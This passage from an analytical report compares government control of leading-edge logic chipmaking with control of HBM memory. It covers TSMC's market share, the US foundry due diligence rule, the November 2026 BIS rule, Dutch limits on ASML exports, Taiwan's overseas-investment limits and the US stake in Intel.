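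If the ban is mainly buying time, then in 2027 CXMT's yield should stay well below SK Hynix's, Huawei should ship the 950DT late or in small numbers, and CXMT's expansion should slow as its stock of foreign tools runs out. If the ban is mainly creating a rival, Cambricon or T-Head should be selling processors with CXMT's HBM3E that year, and a teardown of the 950DT should reveal Chinese dies. New HBM lines running on Chinese tools would be the worst outcome for Washington, which would then have nothing left to withhold.

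The grey-market price of HBM will be the easiest indicator to watch, but it will be harder to interpret than most. It would fall if CXMT began supplying good stacks in volume, if smugglers became more effective, or if Nvidia started delivering the H200s that BIS has already approved.

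## How control of leading-edge logic chips compares

A Chinese designer with plenty of HBM still needs a factory to make its processors. Until 19 November 2026, some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs as new US rules close manufacturing* (2026). A new American rule took effect that day, and TSMC told its staff to halt the affected orders.

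Logic chips look easier for a government to control than memory because one firm makes most of the advanced ones, another makes the machines that print them, and the manufacturer sees every design before producing a chip. But after Washington began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, closing this route took four more years.

### TSMC, its rivals and ASML

Chipmakers label each generation of logic process with a number of nanometres. The number no longer matches any measurement on the chip, but a smaller one means a newer process. Most leading AI processors are made with processes labelled 7 nanometres or less. TSMC's newest process, 2 nanometres, brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), which gives these TrendForce figures for that quarter.

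| Foundry | Home | Revenue | Share of foundry market |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | $40.2 billion | 72.5% |
| Samsung | South Korea | $3.26 billion | 5.9% |
| SMIC | China | Just over $3 billion | 5.4% |

TSMC's share was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share alone gives the market a higher HHI than HBM has when scored by firm. The table understates TSMC's lead in advanced chips because it includes older processes. Estimates of TSMC's share of the most advanced logic are usually around 90 per cent, about the same as its share of advanced packaging.

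Samsung is the only other foundry selling the newest processes to many outside customers. Its revenue grew by 1.8 per cent in the quarter, helped by orders for HBM base dies and higher prices for advanced processes. SMIC's grew by 20 per cent, and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) describes it as closing in on Samsung. However, 蘇 attributes SMIC's growth to early orders from PC makers and to orders for flash memory and the smaller chips that surround AI processors. Those orders don't show that SMIC can make an Nvidia-class processor.

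Intel makes leading-edge processors in the United States, but mostly for itself. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The machines contain light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the US government legal and practical leverage over a Dutch product.

An advanced processor therefore passes through at least two steps that one company dominates, lithography and manufacturing, and usually a third, packaging. A government that can command the company at any one of these steps can stop the chip's production. To stop HBM production by commanding its makers, a government would have to command all three.

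### What a foundry knows about its customers

A memory maker designs its own DRAM chips and sells the same part to many customers, sometimes through distributors. A DDR5 chip for a school laptop may be identical to one for a weapons laboratory's server. BIS can set a technical threshold, as it did with HBM's bandwidth density, but it has to rely on the seller to find out who is buying.

A foundry can't make anything until a customer sends it the complete layout of a chip. It turns the layout into photomasks, the stencils for printing each layer, which are useless for any other chip. By then it knows the size of the die, the process and the number of wafers the customer wants. It can also estimate the number of transistors, which is a rough guide to how powerful the chip is:

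number of transistors ≈ area of die × transistors per unit of area

A die of 250 square millimetres with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, has about 25 billion.

The foundry knows less about what happens to a chip after making it. It can't tell from the layout who will eventually own the chip, and a customer can put two 25-billion-transistor dies in one package to make a 50-billion-transistor processor. Foundries also had trouble detecting customers who misrepresented a design's performance, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

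Huawei exploited this. It had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made the die for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later wrote that exports of unpackaged dies to designers without US approval had let Huawei obtain millions of dies.

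HBM falls between ordinary DRAM and logic. Its makers sell to a small number of processor designers and spend months getting each product approved, so they know their customers well. They will also learn more about the processors as base dies become customised.

### How BIS uses the foundry as a checkpoint

In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs to help them spot restricted designs, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports. BIS still had to show that a suspicious chip was restricted. It reversed this burden of proof in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule.

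Under this rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a restricted AI processor for data centres. The foundry or packaging company needs a licence, even for a phone chip, unless it can overcome the presumption by showing that the chip isn't such a processor. According to ArentFox Schiff, some chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres would otherwise escape the worldwide licence requirement.

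Under the rule, companies could do that in three ways. The table follows 이형두 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, and adds the position since November 2026 of designers with a Chinese parent company.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must establish | Available to a Chinese-owned designer now? |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The designer is on an approved list or has temporary authorised status | In principle, but the approved list has no mainland Chinese companies |
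| Foundry | Its own check shows that the chip is outside the controls | No |
| Approved packaging company | The finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit | No |

The limit applies to the finished chip because, in designs like the two-die processor above, each die would pass the test alone but the two together would fail.

A designer gets onto the approved list by applying to the End-User Review Committee, which also ran the VEU programme. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, the committee applies criteria similar to those for VEU, but also considers designers' ability to prevent misuse of computing resources. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek are on the list. Other designers can have temporary authorised status, and in April BIS (2026) moved their deadline to apply for full approval to 31 December 2026. Applicants may then keep their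 temporary status for 180 days.

Foundries that export to authorised designers have extra duties to examine the customer and the technology and to report to BIS, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. ArentFox Schiff says the reports are quarterly. This is close to what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, because TSMC regularly gives Washington information about designers in other countries. The nearest equivalent for HBM is the occasional report of missing stacks.

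The US government then weakened its own checks on foundries in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce a separate Biden-era rule on AI exports, published in the same week as the foundry rule. The House committee's chairman complained that the announcement had left it unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without those checks, and he urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

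### The November 2026 rule

Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop foundries making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. In November, BIS issued an interim final rule that removed the foundry's and the packaging company's checks for many designers and restricted remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres. This removal applies to any designer located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or with an ultimate parent there, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

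BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. 이형두 describes the scheme the change was meant to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in South-East Asia, split a design to keep each chip under the transistor limit, and order the chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, leaving companies very little time to prepare, though Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit. Even with a month's notice, Chinese customers could not have stockpiled TSMC's processors as they did HBM in December 2024. Samsung could sell finished HBM from stock, but a foundry makes each processor to order and takes about three months to process an advanced wafer.

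BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So BIS, which issues the licences, didn't decide this policy alone.

### What TSMC and Samsung did

TSMC now requires a US licence for affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below. It generally limits those customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TSMC also checks customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States or Europe.

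The conditions on older chips are stricter than the presumption, which starts at 16 nanometres, seems to require. TSMC may be leaving itself a margin for error after the Huawei case. If so, the rule has more effect than its text suggests, because TSMC would rather lose some legal orders than risk filling an illegal one.

Samsung also paused some shipments. Its Chinese customers include Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The pause does not cover everything Samsung makes for them, and nobody has confirmed how many chips are affected.

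Samsung may find the lost orders harder to replace than TSMC does. TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines were full in the second quarter, and its foundry business is twelve times the size of Samsung's. But the AI orders that Chinese designers had at TSMC were for 7-nanometre chips, so excess demand for the newest processes doesn't necessarily help TSMC fill its 7-nanometre lines.

The rule affects many chips unrelated to AI, including those made on decade-old processes for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag*). An industry source quoted by the *Financial Times* expects Washington to license chips for consumer phones but warns that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. This worry is reasonable because BIS has a small staff.

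### TSMC's licence for Nanjing

Like Samsung and SK Hynix, TSMC moved from VEU status to an annual licence at the end of 2025. The licence lets suppliers send items under US export controls to TSMC's Nanjing factory "without the need for individual vendor licenses", according to a statement quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025).

The same kind of licence gives Washington much less power over TSMC than over SK Hynix, which depends far more on its Chinese factories. TSMC's Nanjing factory makes 16-nanometre and older chips and brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024.

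A licence for a factory's tools doesn't cover the sale of its chips. TSMC could have every machine it needs to make 16-nanometre chips in Nanjing and still need a separate American licence to deliver them to a Chinese chip designer in the same city.

### Dutch licences for ASML

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government let the export licence lapse the following year after American officials lobbied against the sale. Blocking EUV sales to China is probably the most effective control in the chip industry. Without EUV, SMIC has to make its most advanced chips with repeated exposures on older immersion machines.

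The Netherlands was slower to restrict the immersion machines. It began requiring licences for the more advanced models in September 2023. A month later the United States extended its rules to two older models, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over their licensing. The Dutch government formally makes the decisions, but on these machines it was following the United States.

Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024. The Dutch and American governments decided which generation of machine China could buy, but did not stop it from buying many of the permitted ones. Huawei's stockpile of HBM grew for much the same reason.

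### Taiwan's limits and the factories in Arizona

Taiwan wants TSMC to keep its newest technology at home. The government must approve large investments abroad, and in 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to refuse them. Late that year, an official described the policy as "N-2", meaning that a factory abroad should be at least two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. The government also owns about 6 per cent of TSMC and has a seat on its board.

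The American government wants TSMC to make leading-edge chips in the United States. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, with a budget of $12 billion. By March 2025, under tariff threats from President Trump, it had raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. The CHIPS Act provided up to $6.6 billion in grants. The first factory began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at the second in 2027.

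Taiwan's limit has not stopped this expansion and may not have slowed it. By 2027 TSMC should be making chips in Taiwan with both its 2-nanometre process and the next one, so 3-nanometre production in Arizona would probably comply, depending on how officials count generations. TSMC also has its own reasons to start new processes in Taiwan, near the engineers who develop them. The limit is weak evidence of government control because a two-generation lag is close to what TSMC would have chosen anyway.

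American pressure has had a clearer effect, because TSMC built in Arizona even though chips cost more to make there and it had concentrated its advanced factories in Taiwan for decades. But TSMC has refused some demands with its government's support. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that American factories make half of the chips America needs and Taiwan supply the other half, but Taiwan's government rejected the idea.

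The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal in January 2026. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and those building chip factories there could import chips free of any future chip tariff, up to 2.5 times a factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times once it was finished. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 a month tariff-free, falling to 30,000 when the plant opened.

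In September, Lutnick was still planning a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. TSMC already has a working American factory as evidence of such a commitment, while SK Hynix has much less to show.

### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, paying with grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

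The US government has an unusual right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent. This would make selling the factories, as some investors had wanted, more expensive for Intel's other shareholders. The government therefore has some influence over who owns the factories, but not over what they make.

Intel needed customers more than shareholders. A month before the government took its stake, Intel had warned that it might stop developing its next major process if it couldn't find a large outside customer. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel that September but didn't promise to use its factories. Apple and Nvidia still decide whether a foundry's process is good enough for their chips, even if the government owns part of the foundry.

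### The five decisions compared

| Decision | Memory | Leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Makers favour cloud companies; Washington bans HBM sales to Chinese companies | TSMC allocates capacity; Washington requires licences for most advanced Chinese designs |
| How much | Makers decide; Washington limits expansion in China | TSMC decides, within what ASML can supply |
| At what price | Makers negotiate with large buyers | TSMC negotiates with designers; Washington takes 25% on some processors for China |
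| Where | Mostly the makers; American incentives have produced little memory so far | TSMC, under pressure from Washington and with Taiwan's approval; Arizona is in production |
| Which generation | Makers and Nvidia; Washington limits what China gets | TSMC and its customers; the Dutch and American governments limit what China gets |

Memory chips have no equivalent of the 25 per cent charge that the US government applies to some processors sold to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the government, JD Supra reports. The more lenient licensing policy for such processors covers only exports from the United States, so those made in Taiwan must enter the country before going to China, according to Pillsbury. The government can then charge its 25 per cent import tariff on them. It has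 collected little so far because Nvidia has shipped very few H200s.

The capacity condition in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lets the agency refuse these sales because of their effect on other customers' supply, but the agency can't tell TSMC how many wafers to make.

### Why memory and logic differ

TSMC's dominance makes the rules easier to apply, because BIS can block most legal access to advanced chips by changing how two companies, TSMC and Samsung, treat their customers. But that dominance also makes TSMC almost impossible to punish, because cutting off its American tools would hurt Nvidia and Apple long before it changed TSMC's behaviour. If losing those tools cut TSMC's output by a fifth, the world would lose about 18 per cent of its most advanced logic chips, nearly twice the share of HBM it would lose from the same cut at SK Hynix.

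It has never needed to go that far, because TSMC depends heavily on American customers. About three-quarters of its revenue in 2025 came from North America and roughly a tenth from China. At the sales level of the second quarter of 2026, those shares would be about $30 billion and $4 billion a quarter, and the November rule affects only part of the Chinese revenue. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, TSMC has a lot of slack. The Korean memory makers have less, because they own large factories in China and Beijing could retaliate against them.

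TSMC's customers have some bargaining power, but less than their size suggests. A designer can take its next chip to Samsung or Intel, but redesigning it for a different process takes a year or more and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Buyers of ordinary DRAM can change suppliers far more easily when there is spare capacity. Switching HBM suppliers is slow because of the approval process, but Nvidia can have three suppliers approved at once.

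Taiwan's government has little reason to resist American controls. Chips made up about a third of Taiwan's exports in 2024, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. In June 2025, Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. South Korea's government has similar reasons to cooperate but more to lose in China. The Dutch government depends on ASML, and in 2024 it promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around Eindhoven, partly because the company had talked about expanding elsewhere.

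The United States has a domestic producer of both memory and logic chips, but neither company gives it a secure supply. Micron has products that customers want but makes very little of its memory in America. Intel has advanced factories in America but made few chips for other companies when the government bought its shares. Washington could turn to TSMC, which has put advanced production in Arizona, to fill the gap in logic chips, but no Korean company has done the same for DRAM.

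Chinese substitutes are furthest along in ordinary DRAM and much weaker in HBM and leading-edge logic. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips and some that are slightly more advanced, but Huawei takes much of that output. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip. Some of Reuters' sources thought around 2030 was a realistic date for that, in which case the Dutch export control on EUV machines will have lasted more than a decade.

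The November rule may strengthen SMIC in the way that the HBM ban helps CXMT. Designers that used TSMC's 7-nanometre process now have to find another factory, and SMIC is the obvious choice. They will probably pay more and wait longer, but SMIC will gain customers and experience.

### Is logic more firmly under state control?

The best evidence that governments control leading-edge logic chips more tightly than memory is the restriction on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch government has kept all of these machines out of China, whereas the ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left Chinese companies with 13 million stacks and a grey market. TSMC's response to the November rule also supports this conclusion. It stopped selling to some long-standing customers within days, and it now investigates their shareholders for the US government.

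However, much of this control is new, and earlier controls failed badly. Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies after the United States banned it from ordering them. Other Chinese designers kept their access to 7-nanometre production until November 2026, some of it legally, because BIS had allowed foundries and packaging companies to do their own checks on the chips. The HBM ban has also leaked, but it is easier to apply because Samsung doesn't have to judge whether a particular stack is dangerous.

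Firms in both industries still decide how much to make and what to charge, even though the American government owns shares in Intel. TSMC's advanced lines were full in 2026, and no government decided how to divide that capacity between customers such as Nvidia and Apple. Governments do control Chinese access to new technology, and more so since November. They also have some control over where chips are made, since TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona that it would probably otherwise have made in Taiwan.

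Licensing for Chinese phone makers will be an early test of how far the control extends. If BIS licenses their chips within a few weeks, the November rule will mostly affect AI processors, as intended. If a backlog develops, a small office in Washington will be deciding which Chinese phones can go on sale, and TSMC and Samsung will have a much stronger reason to lobby against the rule.
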